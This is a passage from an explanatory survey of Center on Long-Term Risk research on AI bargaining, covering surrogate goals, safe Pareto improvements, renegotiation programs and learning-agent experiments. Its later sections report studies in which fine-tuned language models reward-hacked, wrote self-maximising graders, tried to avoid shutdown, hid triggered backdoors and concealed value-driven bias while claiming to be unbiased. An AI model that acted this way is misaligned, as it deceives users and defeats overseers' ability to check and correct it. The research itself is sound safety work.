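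The two sides could do better with a version of surrogate goals. The bandits come unarmed, and the caravan gives in exactly as often as it would if they were armed. No goods are lost in the commotion, so a caravan that gives in gets 4. A caravan that resists drives off the bandits and gets 9.

Once nearly all bandits come unarmed, the merchant who gives the caravan its orders earns about 9 if it always resists and about 4 if it always gives in. So the merchant orders it to resist. Bandits who foresee this will bring their weapons, and if they meet a caravan with orders to resist, people get hurt.

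The bandits could also give up robbing caravans, but that could leave the merchant worse off. Suppose they are rangers who take a toll for keeping the forest clear of monsters. If they leave, the merchant gets −1 instead of the original 3.

Surrogate goals work fully as intended only if the merchant chooses how tough the caravan should be as if the bandits still carried weapons. Kovařík argued that this is often unrealistic. Even if nobody means to cheat, this condition can fail because merchants who happen to send tougher caravans make more money, and others copy them.

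Making each conflict less harmful can increase the total harm if people respond by taking more risks. Suppose safer cars in the Chicken game reduce the harm from a crash from 10 to 2. In the random equilibrium, each driver now drives on half the time instead of one time in ten. They crash an average of 25 times in a hundred games instead of once, and the average loss from crashes rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per game.

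Oesterheld replied that he and his colleagues already knew of this requirement, and that it is easy to satisfy in some situations. Two people could send lawyers to negotiate and pay them as if the surrogate threats were real. The lawyers would then have no reason to be tougher than usual, even if their clients asked them to be. A client could still hire a more aggressive lawyer, however. Likewise, an AI that adopts a surrogate goal immediately will make all its later decisions with that goal in mind.

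Kovařík accepted that surrogate goals would work in some settings. They look most promising for an AI that makes its own bargaining decisions after adopting the goal. The objection is stronger when a company or government keeps adjusting how aggressive its AI is, because the people adjusting it don't care about the platinum sphere.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, first presented in 2021, defines the general idea using players who send representatives to play a game for them. The players trust their representatives' judgement but can't predict what the representatives will do, and may not even be able to assign probabilities to their actions.

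Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert. Normally each commission would raise an army whether or not it demanded the desert, because a country with an army can invade one without. If both then demand the desert, the two countries fight a devastating war.

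Suppose the two parliaments agree that neither commission may raise an army, and that they will pay the commissions as if incompatible demands without armies were as bad as a war. Each commission then faces the same choice as before, with the same rewards. If one would have given way before, it still does. If both would have demanded the desert with armies, they should both demand it without them, which leaves the countries with an unresolved dispute instead of a war.

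Formally, let Γ be the original game and Π(Γ) the outcome the representatives reach when they play it. A modified game Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty

where u gives the original players' real payoffs and the inequality must hold for every player. Without this requirement of certainty, the players would have to estimate how the original game was likely to turn out before they could say whether a change was an improvement. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), the announcement of a talk by the computer scientist Nathaniel Sauerberg, adds that players may disagree about this or hide what they really expect in order to bargain better.

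The certainty depends on two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that they never choose an action if another would be better for them no matter what the other representatives do. The second is that they play isomorphic games in the same way. Games are isomorphic if relabeling the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs makes them identical.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a modified game is an SPI exactly when every outcome the representatives might reach in the original game corresponds to outcomes in the new game that are at least as good for everyone. They also show that SPIs can be equilibria of program games. Under their two assumptions, deciding whether a game has an SPI is NP-complete, so the calculation may be impractical for large games. The problem is much easier if the players can invent new actions for their representatives and choose the outcome of each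 combination of those actions.

Sometimes one player can make an SPI alone. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource that the second robot controls. Whatever the second robot does, the first gains by stealing from the resource, so the second restricts access, which slows both down. If the first robot's owner commits it not to steal, the second robot can relax its controls and both owners benefit. A later paper, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025), extends this kind of reasoning to a single person who decides which game other agents will play.

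The two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60 per cent of a resource could also use an SPI. Say the resource is worth 100, each AI has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. Their demands are incompatible, so they fight and get 30 each on average. They could instead agree in advance to accept the result of a simulated war, which would give them 50 each on average.

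Neither AI has to lower its demand or accept the other's idea of fairness. If one demands 60 and the other 40, they divide the resource that way with or without the agreement. DiGiovanni considers SPIs unusually robust for these reasons. As long as each side's demands stay the same, an SPI doesn't make either side easier to exploit or incompatible demands more likely.

### Agreements that outsiders can check

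Each country can trust the agreement over the desert only if it knows how the other is actually rewarding its commission. This could be very hard to verify if a few politicians decide it privately. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore look for SPIs that use only promises about visible actions. Others can see if someone breaks such a promise, so courts or the fear of a bad reputation might enforce it.

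In the main example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by making an announcement or by sending its navy. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both make announcements, they agree on joint control and get 2 each. If both send their navies, they fight and get −10 each.

The countries agree to write down "navy" or "announcement" before any ships sail, and then to carry out a plan that depends on what they wrote. Some of these plans use a lottery, which the countries can run with public random numbers so that everyone can check the result. The first country's payoff is listed first.

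| What they write | Payoffs without the agreement | Average payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first writes "navy" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only the second writes "navy" | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both write "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The extra value comes from options that neither country would normally choose. If both claim the entire seaway, including each other's established waters, and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1. Together this makes 7, more than the 5 they would normally get when one country prevails. A lottery that favours the first country two times in three gives it 5 on average and the second country 2. When both write "navy", a coin toss decides between joint control and a real battle, which averages −4. (The paper prints −5.5 for this case, but that doesn't fit its own formula for the new payoffs,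 which is 0.6 times the old payoff plus 2.)

This agreement scales down the gains from sending the navy along with the losses, so it doesn't reward aggression in the way that safer cars do in Chicken. With or without it, a country does better by choosing the navy only if it thinks the chance of the other doing the same is below 3 in 13, or about 23 per cent. So there is good reason to expect both countries to write down what they would have done anyway.

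Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider promises never to take certain actions, which they call disarmament. Deciding whether any such promise would be an SPI is NP-complete, but an efficient method exists for agreements like the one over the seaway, which allow lotteries. A third possibility is for all the players to prove what they would have done and jointly commit to something better. An SPI then exists whenever the players might otherwise have reached a wasteful outcome. This needs much more transparency, since a country would have to prove what it would have done in a situation that never happened.

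### Renegotiation

Even if an SPI makes everyone better off, each player still has to want to use it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) study whether players would want to when they have beliefs about what the others will probably do, though these beliefs may be wrong. As in other program games, the players submit programs that can read each other's code.

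Their example is two people whose AI assistants have to arrange a meeting. There are three possible slots, and the meeting takes place only if both assistants choose the same one. The first slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second. The second slot is worth 1 to the first person and 3 to the second. The third is worth 1 to each, and both get 0 if they don't meet. If each assistant expects the other to give way, both insist on their own person's favourite slot and the meeting doesn't happen.

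A renegotiation program contains a default program, which is whatever the player would otherwise have submitted. It works like this:

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, follow the default.
2. If it does, work out what would happen if both followed their defaults.
3. If that would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, carry out the improvement. Otherwise follow the defaults.

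With these programs, the assistants discover that their defaults clash. They could then agree on the third slot, which gives each person 1 instead of 0.

A player who is willing to renegotiate might look weak. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players prefer renegotiation if they are certain that others won't punish them for it. Not punishing means that when two programs fail to agree on an improvement, each treats the other exactly as it would have treated the other's default program. Renegotiation then either changes nothing or makes both players better off. The result also assumes that players who expect to do equally well either way will choose to renegotiate.

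Renegotiating differs from backing down when demands clash. DiGiovanni's *Taboo "equilibrium"* gives an example in which Alice has registered her program on a server where Bob can read it before choosing his own. Reading it would let him avoid a conflict. But Alice may have written her program to demand more from anyone who looks first, because such people are probably ready to give way. Bob may therefore prefer to commit without looking. Rivals have the same reason to demand more from a program that lowers its demands after detecting a clash. A renegotiation program doesn't give them that reason, because rivals lose the chance to renegotiate if they demand more from it than they would from the program's default.

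### How much renegotiation can guarantee

The programs still have to propose the same improvement. If one assistant will renegotiate only to the first slot and the other only to the second, there is no meeting. To make agreement more likely, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program list every outcome it would accept. If the lists overlap, a rule chosen beforehand picks an outcome from the overlap, such that no other outcome in the overlap is better for both players. Each program's list can depend on what the other would accept.

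With these lists, each player can get at least their "Pareto meet minimum", which is the lowest payoff they get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no player can do better without another doing worse. In the scheduling example, the first and second slots are both efficient, and each person's worst payoff from them is 1. So each person is guaranteed 1, which is what the third slot would give them. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton say more simply in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that each player gets no less than they would from the trade they like least.

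Accepting this minimum is safe because it gives the other player no reason to bargain harder. For example, if the first assistant adds the third slot to its list, the second person gets 1 from that slot, which is no better than giving in and accepting the first slot. So the second assistant has no reason to hold out for the third slot.

Offering the third slot can still leave the first person worse off. Suppose the assistants would otherwise agree to toss a coin between the first slot and no meeting, which is worth 1.5 on average to the first person and 0.5 to the second. If both lists also include the third slot, the rule might pick that instead, and the first person would get only 1. The lists therefore have to depend on each other, so that the first assistant can offer the third slot only to programs with which its own person would otherwise get less than 1.

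The same reasoning explains why neither person is guaranteed more than the minimum. Tossing a coin between the first two slots would give each person 2 on average, which is better than 1. But if the first assistant offers the coin toss, the second has a reason to stop accepting the first slot, since refusing it now leads to 2 on average instead of 1. The second assistant faces the same problem, so both may decide not to offer the coin toss. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players can get stuck at the minimum this way, even if they keep renegotiating.

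The value of the minimum depends on the dispute. If the two AIs that demand 60 per cent could agree only on splits between 60–40 and 40–60, each would be guaranteed 40, which beats the 30 they expect from war. But if either AI could end up with everything, the worst efficient outcome for the other is 0, so the guarantee adds nothing to the 30 they already expect. It would still matter a great deal if war left each with −500. The result therefore offers the most protection against wars that are worse than complete surrender, which are the wars CLR worries about most.

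The proof assumes that players commit at the same time, know one another's payoffs and can read one another's programs exactly. It also assumes that when one player adds these safe fallback outcomes to its list, the other player won't respond by removing outcomes the first player would have liked. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave open which realistic conditions would violate this last assumption.

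### Why an AI might refuse

In a 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni asks why an AI might still reject an SPI. An obvious reason is that the other side might demand more once a failed negotiation does less harm. In the example of the simulated war, an AI that faces a demand for 60 would accept 40 if it expected refusal to lead to a real war, which would give it only 30 on average. If refusal would lead to a simulated war that gives it 50 on average, it has no reason to accept 40. An AI that expects its rivals to reason this way might prefer to keep the risk of a real war.

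The natural solution is for an AI to agree to an SPI only if the other side would make the same demands whether or not it agreed. DiGiovanni calls this condition participation independence. When it holds, agreeing doesn't weaken the AI's bargaining position. But the AI must be able to check what the other side would have demanded if it had refused.

Participation independence doesn't fully answer Kovařík's objection. An AI might demand 60 per cent from everyone because it expects most of its rivals to use SPIs, although it would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known in advance that a particular rival wouldn't. It treats participants and non-participants alike, but the prospect of SPIs has still made it more aggressive. A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, rules this out by requiring the AI to make the same demand it would have made with that knowledge. Researchers disagree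 about whether the stricter condition is necessary.

How cautious an AI's demands are depends partly on whether they are set before or after it adopts a surrogate goal. An AI that adopts the goal first has something to lose from threats against that goal, so it has a reason to be cautious when it decides what to demand. If developers fix its demands first, knowing that they will add a surrogate goal later, they have much less reason to hold back.

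An AI might also refuse an SPI to look tough. Agreeing to one shows some willingness to respond to what others do, and a rival that takes no part in SPIs might see this as weakness and demand more. A related argument is that an AI should ignore all offers of SPIs because responding to an offer means "moving second". DiGiovanni doesn't find this convincing without an explanation of why responding to this kind of offer would lead to a worse deal.

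One way to discourage rivals from demanding more is to offer the fallback outcome only to those who don't bargain harder against AIs that use SPIs. Rivals who raise their demands then lose the fallback that made doing so seem safe. This works if rivals look closely at the terms, but it may fail if they rely on a crude signal, such as whether an AI uses SPIs at all. DiGiovanni also acknowledges that the published renegotiation program offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation, so the researchers need to revise it.

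Finally, two AIs may both want an SPI but insist on different ones. Suppose one of them has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over the resource worth 100, and that, after subtracting the damage from fighting, war is worth 40 to it and 20 to its rival. A simulated war would give them 60 and 40 on average, and an even split would give them 50 each. Either arrangement is better for both AIs than a real war, but the stronger AI prefers the simulated war and the weaker one prefers the even split, so they will still fight if neither accepts the other's proposal.

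Oesterheld has pointed out that this matters less in some disputes. If every SPI that can't be improved further removes the most destructive outcome, the parties have much less to lose by accepting the one they like less. Renegotiation with lists of acceptable outcomes can also keep the AIs from doing worse than the Pareto meet minimum, provided they hold the right beliefs about each other. To do better than that minimum, they still have to bargain over which improvement to accept.

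## What have experiments with learning agents and language models found?

Clifton hoped that researchers could learn about conflict between far more powerful AI systems by experimenting on existing ones. Clifton expected transformative AI to have quite a different design, but thought that some features of deep learning might carry over, and that experiments could lay useful groundwork even if none did. The early experiments used small neural networks playing simple games. Since 2025, most of the work has used large language models, mainly to study how they pick up harmful traits in training.

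### A recipe for cooperation

The agenda sketches a general way to get two reinforcement learning agents to cooperate. Such agents try out actions and come to prefer those that earn more reward. The agents or their owners first agree on a welfare function, a formula that scores how good an outcome is for the two agents together. Each agent then follows the plan with the highest score, watches for signs that the other has abandoned it, and punishes the other if it finds any.

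Clifton lists several welfare functions, including these two:

Utilitarian: w = V₁ + V₂

Nash: w = (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂)

V₁ and V₂ are the rewards that the two agents can expect under a plan, and d₁ and d₂ are what they would get if cooperation broke down. Suppose d₁ and d₂ are both 0. A plan that gives the first agent 10 and the second agent 0 has a utilitarian score of 10, while a plan that gives each agent 4 has a score of 8. Their Nash scores are 0 and 16, so the even plan ranks higher under the Nash function.

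The utilitarian ranking also depends on the units in which each agent's rewards are measured, while the Nash ranking does not. If we double all the second agent's rewards, the utilitarian scores become 10 and 12, so the even plan now ranks higher under the utilitarian function too. The Nash scores become 0 and 32, which leaves the ranking unchanged. This gives the Nash function an advantage when two AI systems have different goals, because it is hard to say how much of one system's reward is worth a unit of the other's.

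But the Nash function gives more to an agent with a better fallback. If two agents divide ten units and would get nothing without a deal, each receives five. If the first would get two units without a deal, it receives six. Clifton suggests setting the fallback at what an agent can guarantee itself against a hostile opponent, or at what it would get if both agents learned independently. The agents may disagree about which to use.

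An agent can detect cheating by comparing the other agent's actions with the agreed plan. If it can't see those actions, it can check whether its own rewards are lower than they should be, or train a model to estimate the probability that the other is cooperating. An agent that finds cheating could do everything it can to hurt the other forever, a strategy known as grim trigger. If agents always detect cheating correctly, two agents using this strategy are in equilibrium and never have to punish each other.

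Clifton calls grim trigger extremely dangerous, and it did badly in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's studies of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If detection is imperfect, a single false alarm ends cooperation for good. With a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in each round, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one in a hundred rounds. The agenda suggests more forgiving punishments, like those in tit for tat.

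### Agents that keep learning

*Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) applies this method to agents that keep learning after their owners deploy them. Each owner chooses a learning algorithm, and their payoff is the average reward their agent earns over time. The two algorithms form a learning equilibrium if neither owner could do better by deploying a different one.

The learning tit-for-tat algorithm trains two policies at once. The cooperative policy learns to maximise the sum of both players' rewards, which is the utilitarian welfare function. The punishment policy learns to minimise the other player's reward.

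A cooperative learning agent has to experiment, so it will sometimes defect just to find out what happens. Its opponent sees only the action, which makes it hard to know when to punish. Learning tit-for-tat therefore compares two explanations of the other agent's recent actions. Either that agent is learning to cooperate, with some random experimentation, or it is following some arbitrary policy. If the arbitrary policy fits clearly better, learning tit-for-tat punishes for one episode of 20 moves and then checks again. It also announces that it is punishing, so that the other agent doesn't mistake the punishment for a fresh defection.

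Clifton and Riché tested this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using the agenda's payoffs plus a little random noise, and in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. A player gets 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2, which leaves the pair worse off overall.

In both games, two copies of learning tit-for-tat settled on the best joint outcome. Learning tit-for-tat also played against an "exploiter" that runs the same test on itself and cheats only when it predicts it won't be caught. The exploiter eventually cooperated too, apparently because it came to expect punishment. Against an ordinary selfish learner that never adapted this way, learning tit-for-tat kept punishing, and both players' payoffs were low.

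The results over a shorter period of 4,000 moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma are less clear. An agent can punish only when 95 per cent of its resampled data indicate defection, or it can be more suspicious and punish at 55 per cent.

| First agent | Second agent | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Learning tit-for-tat, 95% | Learning tit-for-tat, 95% | −1.11, −1.11 |
| Learning tit-for-tat, 55% | Learning tit-for-tat, 55% | −1.28, −1.20 |
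| Learning tit-for-tat, 95% | Exploiter, 95% | −1.41, −0.98 |
| Learning tit-for-tat, 55% | Exploiter, 95% | −0.91, −1.81 |

Full cooperation would give each agent −1. Two cautious agents come close to this, while two suspicious ones lose more, probably because they punish innocent experiments. But the exploiter beats the cautious agent and loses to the suspicious one. When Clifton and Riché treated the choice of settings as a game between the owners, in the only equilibrium the first owner chose the cautious setting 88 per cent of the time and the second deployed an exploiter 12 per cent of the time. So an owner can benefit from some cheating over a short period, although every pairing they tried eventually reached mutual cooperation.

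The recipe succeeds here under favorable conditions. There are only two agents, and each knows exactly what the other is rewarded for. In a real negotiation, an agent might misrepresent its goals to get a better plan. Both agents also use the same welfare function, and Clifton and Riché say little about how rival owners would agree on one.

### When agents disagree about what is fair

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied what happens when the owners of AI systems don't agree. Stastny did part of the work as an intern at CLR, and the coauthors included Clifton, Riché and Allan Dafoe, who was then at DeepMind. They had in mind two companies that separately train AI systems to negotiate and then deploy them without talking to each other.

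The simplest example is a version of the game Bach or Stravinsky. Two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers, and they get nothing if they go to different concerts.

| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The players in this game only have to choose the same concert. Neither can gain by cheating, as a suspect in the Prisoner's Dilemma can by informing on the other. But three reasonable ideas of fairness lead to three different ways of choosing the concert.

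| Agreement | Payoffs | Sum (utilitarian) | Product (Nash) | Smaller payoff (egalitarian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 4, 1 | **5** | 4 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | **4.5** | 1.5 |
| Always Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | 4 | **2** |

Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. It doesn't arise in every bargaining problem. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 for one concert and 2 and 3 for the other, a coin toss would be acceptable under every welfare function that treats the players alike. Welfare functions can also rule out some demands. If the choice were between payoffs of 15 and 10 and payoffs of 1 and 11, the second player couldn't use any such function to justify holding out for the 11.

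The experiments compared two games that have one obvious way to cooperate (the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game) with two that have several (the repeated concert game and a new version of the Coin Game). In the new version, both players have to act together to collect some coins, and only the player of the matching colour can collect each of the others. The players earn the most in total by always collecting the joint coins, but this benefits one of them more. A rule that gives weight to equality would sometimes let the other player take a coin alone.

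Stastny and colleagues trained agents with two methods. LOLA makes each agent take account of how its behaviour affects what the other learns. The second is a tit-for-tat method that works with any chosen welfare function. They then tested agents with the partners they had trained with (self-play) and with agents from separate training runs (cross-play). The scoring was lenient, since a pair got full marks if its result was the best possible according to at least one of the welfare functions in the experiment.

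In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents that had not trained together usually cooperated. In the other two games, performance in cross-play fell slightly when the agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, but its training runs settled on different concerts, so agents from different runs often failed to meet. In the new Coin Game, some tit-for-tat agents treated actions based on a different welfare function as cheating and punished them.

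The researchers then gave agents a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of a single one. If such an agent detects that the other is following a different welfare function, it chooses again from its set. It punishes only real defection. This greatly improved cooperation. In the concert game, agents failed to cooperate only when their sets did not overlap.

However, a flexible player can do worse than a stubborn one. If the first player accepts either concert and the second insists on Stravinsky, they go to Stravinsky and the first player gets 2. If the first player insists on Bach and the second is flexible, the first gets 4. If each insists on their own favorite, both get nothing, so the owners again face a game of Chicken, this time over how flexible to make their agents. The same problem arises for CLR's later renegotiation programs, which list the outcomes they will accept.

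These experiments come closer to the agenda's central claim than any others connected with it, because they produce a small-scale version of the dispute over fairness that Kokotajlo feared. They don't show how often such disputes would occur. The researchers chose which welfare functions to give their agents, and the agents couldn't discuss that choice. Stastny and colleagues suggested training agents to deliberate together about which principles to use, which is much easier to imagine with language models than with the small networks they had.

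Language models seem to start out inclined to cooperate, but training can remove this tendency. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a paper from outside CLR, applied standard reinforcement learning to language models in social dilemmas. The models became opportunistic and could exploit even advanced commercial models. A training method that, like LOLA, accounts for how opponents learn moved them towards cooperation without making them easy to exploit.

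### How narrow training can spread harm

CLR's own language-model experiments have been about personas. The group worries most about malicious ones, because a malicious model could do much more harm than one that only makes mistakes. The best-known result is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), whose first author, Jan Betley, works at another research group, Truthful AI. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes the group's part in it as a collaboration.

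Betley and his co-authors fine-tuned language models, which means training an already capable model a little further on a small set of examples. In the examples, a user asks for help with code, and the assistant writes code with security holes without mentioning them. In conversations unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned models then asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, but every affected model sometimes behaved well.

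Control experiments help to explain this. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the models behaved differently from "jailbroken" ones, which have learned to accept harmful requests. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the wider misalignment didn't appear. So the insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause the effect, and what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions seems to matter. In another experiment, models that learned to write insecure code only when a trigger was present were misaligned only when they saw the trigger, so a tester who didn't know about it would have found nothing wrong.

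A later version of the study appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. It reports misaligned answers in up to 50 per cent of cases and states that many aspects of the effect remain unexplained.

*School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Mia Taylor, James Chua and colleagues, fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4.1 and two Qwen3 models on examples of reward hacking. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly, as when a coding model tampers with the tests its program has to pass. Taylor, who was CLR's research director until August 2025, and her colleagues collected more than a thousand examples of this on small tasks such as writing a poem or a simple function. Unlike insecure code, which can do real damage, these examples were harmless in themselves.

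The models went on to hack new tasks. They tended to choose graders who knew less, and when they had to write their own reward functions, they wrote ones that gave them the maximum score. GPT-4.1 also showed misalignment unrelated to hacking. It wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to avoid being shut down.

In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anders Cairns Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 on examples that contain no bad behaviour. The assistant in these examples says it likes unpopular music, architecture, atmospheres and other things. The trained model gave misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time on the questions from the original emergent misalignment study. Comparisons with other sets of preferences indicated that the unpopularity of the assistant's tastes caused the misalignment. Woodruff also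 ruled out the possibility that the examples carried hidden traces of misalignment from the model that wrote them, since nobody had trained or told that model to misbehave.

A plausible reading is that a model learns what sort of character would give the answers in its training data, and then plays that character elsewhere. If so, developers can't make a model safe just by removing harmful examples. Taylor and her co-authors, however, called their evidence preliminary and wanted to see more realistic tasks and training methods. Other researchers have since trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable flaws. Both became frequent reward hackers, even on new kinds of task, but showed essentially no undesired behaviour on tests of character. The wider misalignment may therefore depend on the training method as well as on the behaviour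 rewarded.

The connection with conflict is indirect. A model that talks about dictatorship when answering a question has no rival, no settlement to refuse, and nothing to lose by being cruel. Predicting its behaviour in a standoff would require knowing whether it would keep up the malicious persona when a deal was available and fighting would harm its own interests. A malicious model might still negotiate shrewdly and prefer a good deal to a war. The experiments do support a narrower claim that the agenda depends on, which is that training can give an AI harmful motives that nobody intended and that have no obvious link to the task.

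### Preventing unwanted traits from spreading

CLR led the work on a countermeasure called inoculation prompting, which Daniel Tan, Woodruff and colleagues described in a 2025 paper. Training data often teach a model something unwanted along with something useful. With inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to each training example telling the model to show the unwanted trait, then remove the instruction when the model is in use.

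In a simple test, every answer in the training data was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" was added during training, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists three uses against more serious problems. Inoculation reduced emergent misalignment, protected models against backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour), and limited subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data. Anthropic has found that the method also works against reward hacking.

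The proposed explanation for why asking for bad behaviour in training makes a model behave better later is that the request makes the behaviour unsurprising. An instruction to speak Spanish, for example, makes the Spanish answers unsurprising, so training puts little pressure on the model to change how it speaks in general. This also fits the result about the computer security class, where the user's request already explains the insecure code.

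CLR's researchers have since found problems with the method. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026), Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke point out that a model may learn to show a trait only when the prompt contains the wording used in training. If researchers train with a fixed instruction and test without it, the unwanted trait may disappear only because the wording has changed. Even a meaningless instruction can have this effect, and the useful trait may weaken along with the unwanted one.

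Riché and Warncke studied this across seven experimental set-ups. When they varied the wording of the instruction during training, the useful trait came back, but so did more of the unwanted one. Some of the method's apparent success therefore probably came from how it was tested.

Another weakness is that a user's prompt may still bring out the unwanted trait if it resembles the training instruction. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), by Kajetan Dymkiewicz, Tim Farrelly and colleagues, proposes a fix called stratified inoculation prompting. Developers select examples they are confident are safe and pair them with a variety of ordinary prompts, so that the model is also trained to behave well without the special instruction. The unwanted trait then appeared no more than in a model trained on clean data. A safe set of 5 per cent was enough, provided that the developers repeated it until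 it made up a quarter of the training.

Inoculation adapters, also from 2026, replace the instruction with a small set of extra weights that researchers can attach to a model and later remove. Researchers first train one adapter to produce the unwanted trait. They then freeze it and attach it to the model while they train a second adapter on the mixed data. Because the first adapter already produces the trait, training pushes the second less toward it. They then discard the first adapter and keep the second.

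The researchers compared adapters with inoculation prompting and three other methods in nine set-ups and five model families. Adapters offered a better trade-off between keeping the useful trait and suppressing the unwanted one, though the confidence intervals are wide, so the margin is uncertain. They work on traits that no prompt can reliably produce, and they create fewer unexpected backdoors than inoculation prompting. But versions of the adapters that kept more of the useful trait generally suppressed the unwanted one less and created more backdoors.

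An outside comparison also suggests that prompting alone is a partial remedy. In *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"*, models trained with the best general inoculation prompt still hacked rewards about half the time when deployed. Another method, which first taught the model about a persona with a chosen set of motives, reduced this to about 10 per cent, but it failed completely without an initial round of training on examples of that persona.

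These methods matter to CLR mainly as a possible way to keep a malicious persona from forming. They could be useful even if CLR is wrong about AI conflict, because developers would still want to prevent models from giving harmful advice, such as telling people to poison their husbands. But to use them, developers must know which trait to inoculate against, and they would have had no obvious reason to inoculate a model against misalignment before training it on unusual tastes in music.

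### Answers that depend on a model's own values

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that on practical questions whose answers are hard to check, models let their own preferences influence the information they give, often without telling the user. Truthful AI led this study too, with contributions from CLR's Niels Warncke.

In one test, a user is thinking of investing in an AI company and asks how likely it is that the AI bubble will burst. Claude Opus 4.8, made by Anthropic, gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and mostly failed to disclose this. In other tests, models were influenced by preferences for morally good outcomes and for some human leisure activities over others.

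Models differed a lot in how open they were about their bias. On a task requiring rough numerical estimates, Claude models wrote in their reasoning that their answers were unbiased when they weren't, while Qwen models explained how their values were biasing their answers. Betley and colleagues regard this as a distinct problem from flattering the user or hacking a reward, and think current alignment training doesn't deal with it adequately.

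Such a bias might matter in a dispute, although the study didn't test one. In the earlier example of the territory worth 100, where war costs each country 20, the countries have plenty of room to settle if they estimate their chances of winning accurately. Suppose instead that each relies on a loyal but overoptimistic AI adviser, and the advisers put their countries' chances at 80 and 65 per cent. The countries then expect 60 and 45 from a war, which adds up to more than the whole territory, so no division will satisfy both. Advisers that disliked war might instead make both sides too pessimistic and so help them settle. Either way, the people in charge would be basing their decision on a preference they didn't know their advisers had.

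### Do models rule out safe Pareto improvements?

CLR's other recent tests are about bargaining. An AI can lose the chance to use a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) by binding itself too early. For example, a model might help a company set up a negotiating agent that can never accept less than 60 per cent or consider any further proposal. If a rival did the same, it would be too late to replace a real war with a simulated one.

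A well-meant safety rule could have a similar effect. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have avoided this at little risk by letting the AI adopt a surrogate goal when it cannot consult a human.

The 2026 agenda on SPIs therefore proposes to test whether current models:

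- make or recommend commitments that would rule out SPIs, including when a user asks for them;
- fail to suggest an SPI when one is clearly advisable;
- misunderstand what an SPI is, even with a definition in front of them;
- make plain mistakes in reasoning about SPIs, or are far too confident about questions that experts still dispute;
- rush into a high-stakes decision when they have the time and tools to look into alternatives.

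The planned tests start with ordinary chat and move on to negotiations between models that instruct sub-agents. Later tests would use more realistic settings, such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy.

It is hard to decide what counts as a failure, because a model that refuses to make its demand conditional may have a good reason, such as the risk of being exploited. DiGiovanni therefore wants to look for unambiguous errors, such as a model that gets the definition wrong or rejects an SPI because it misunderstands the other side's incentives. He is also wary of trying to change how models bargain in general, because this could have large and harmful side effects.

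This research has so far produced more methods than evidence. In its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center on Long-Term Risk said it had posted a brief report on initial tests of whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. *Evals for SPI-incompatible behavior and reasoning* announces a guide to this work, with a suggested workflow, next steps and a rough account of which errors are clearly bad. It gives no failure rates for any model, but collaborators can ask for access to the code.

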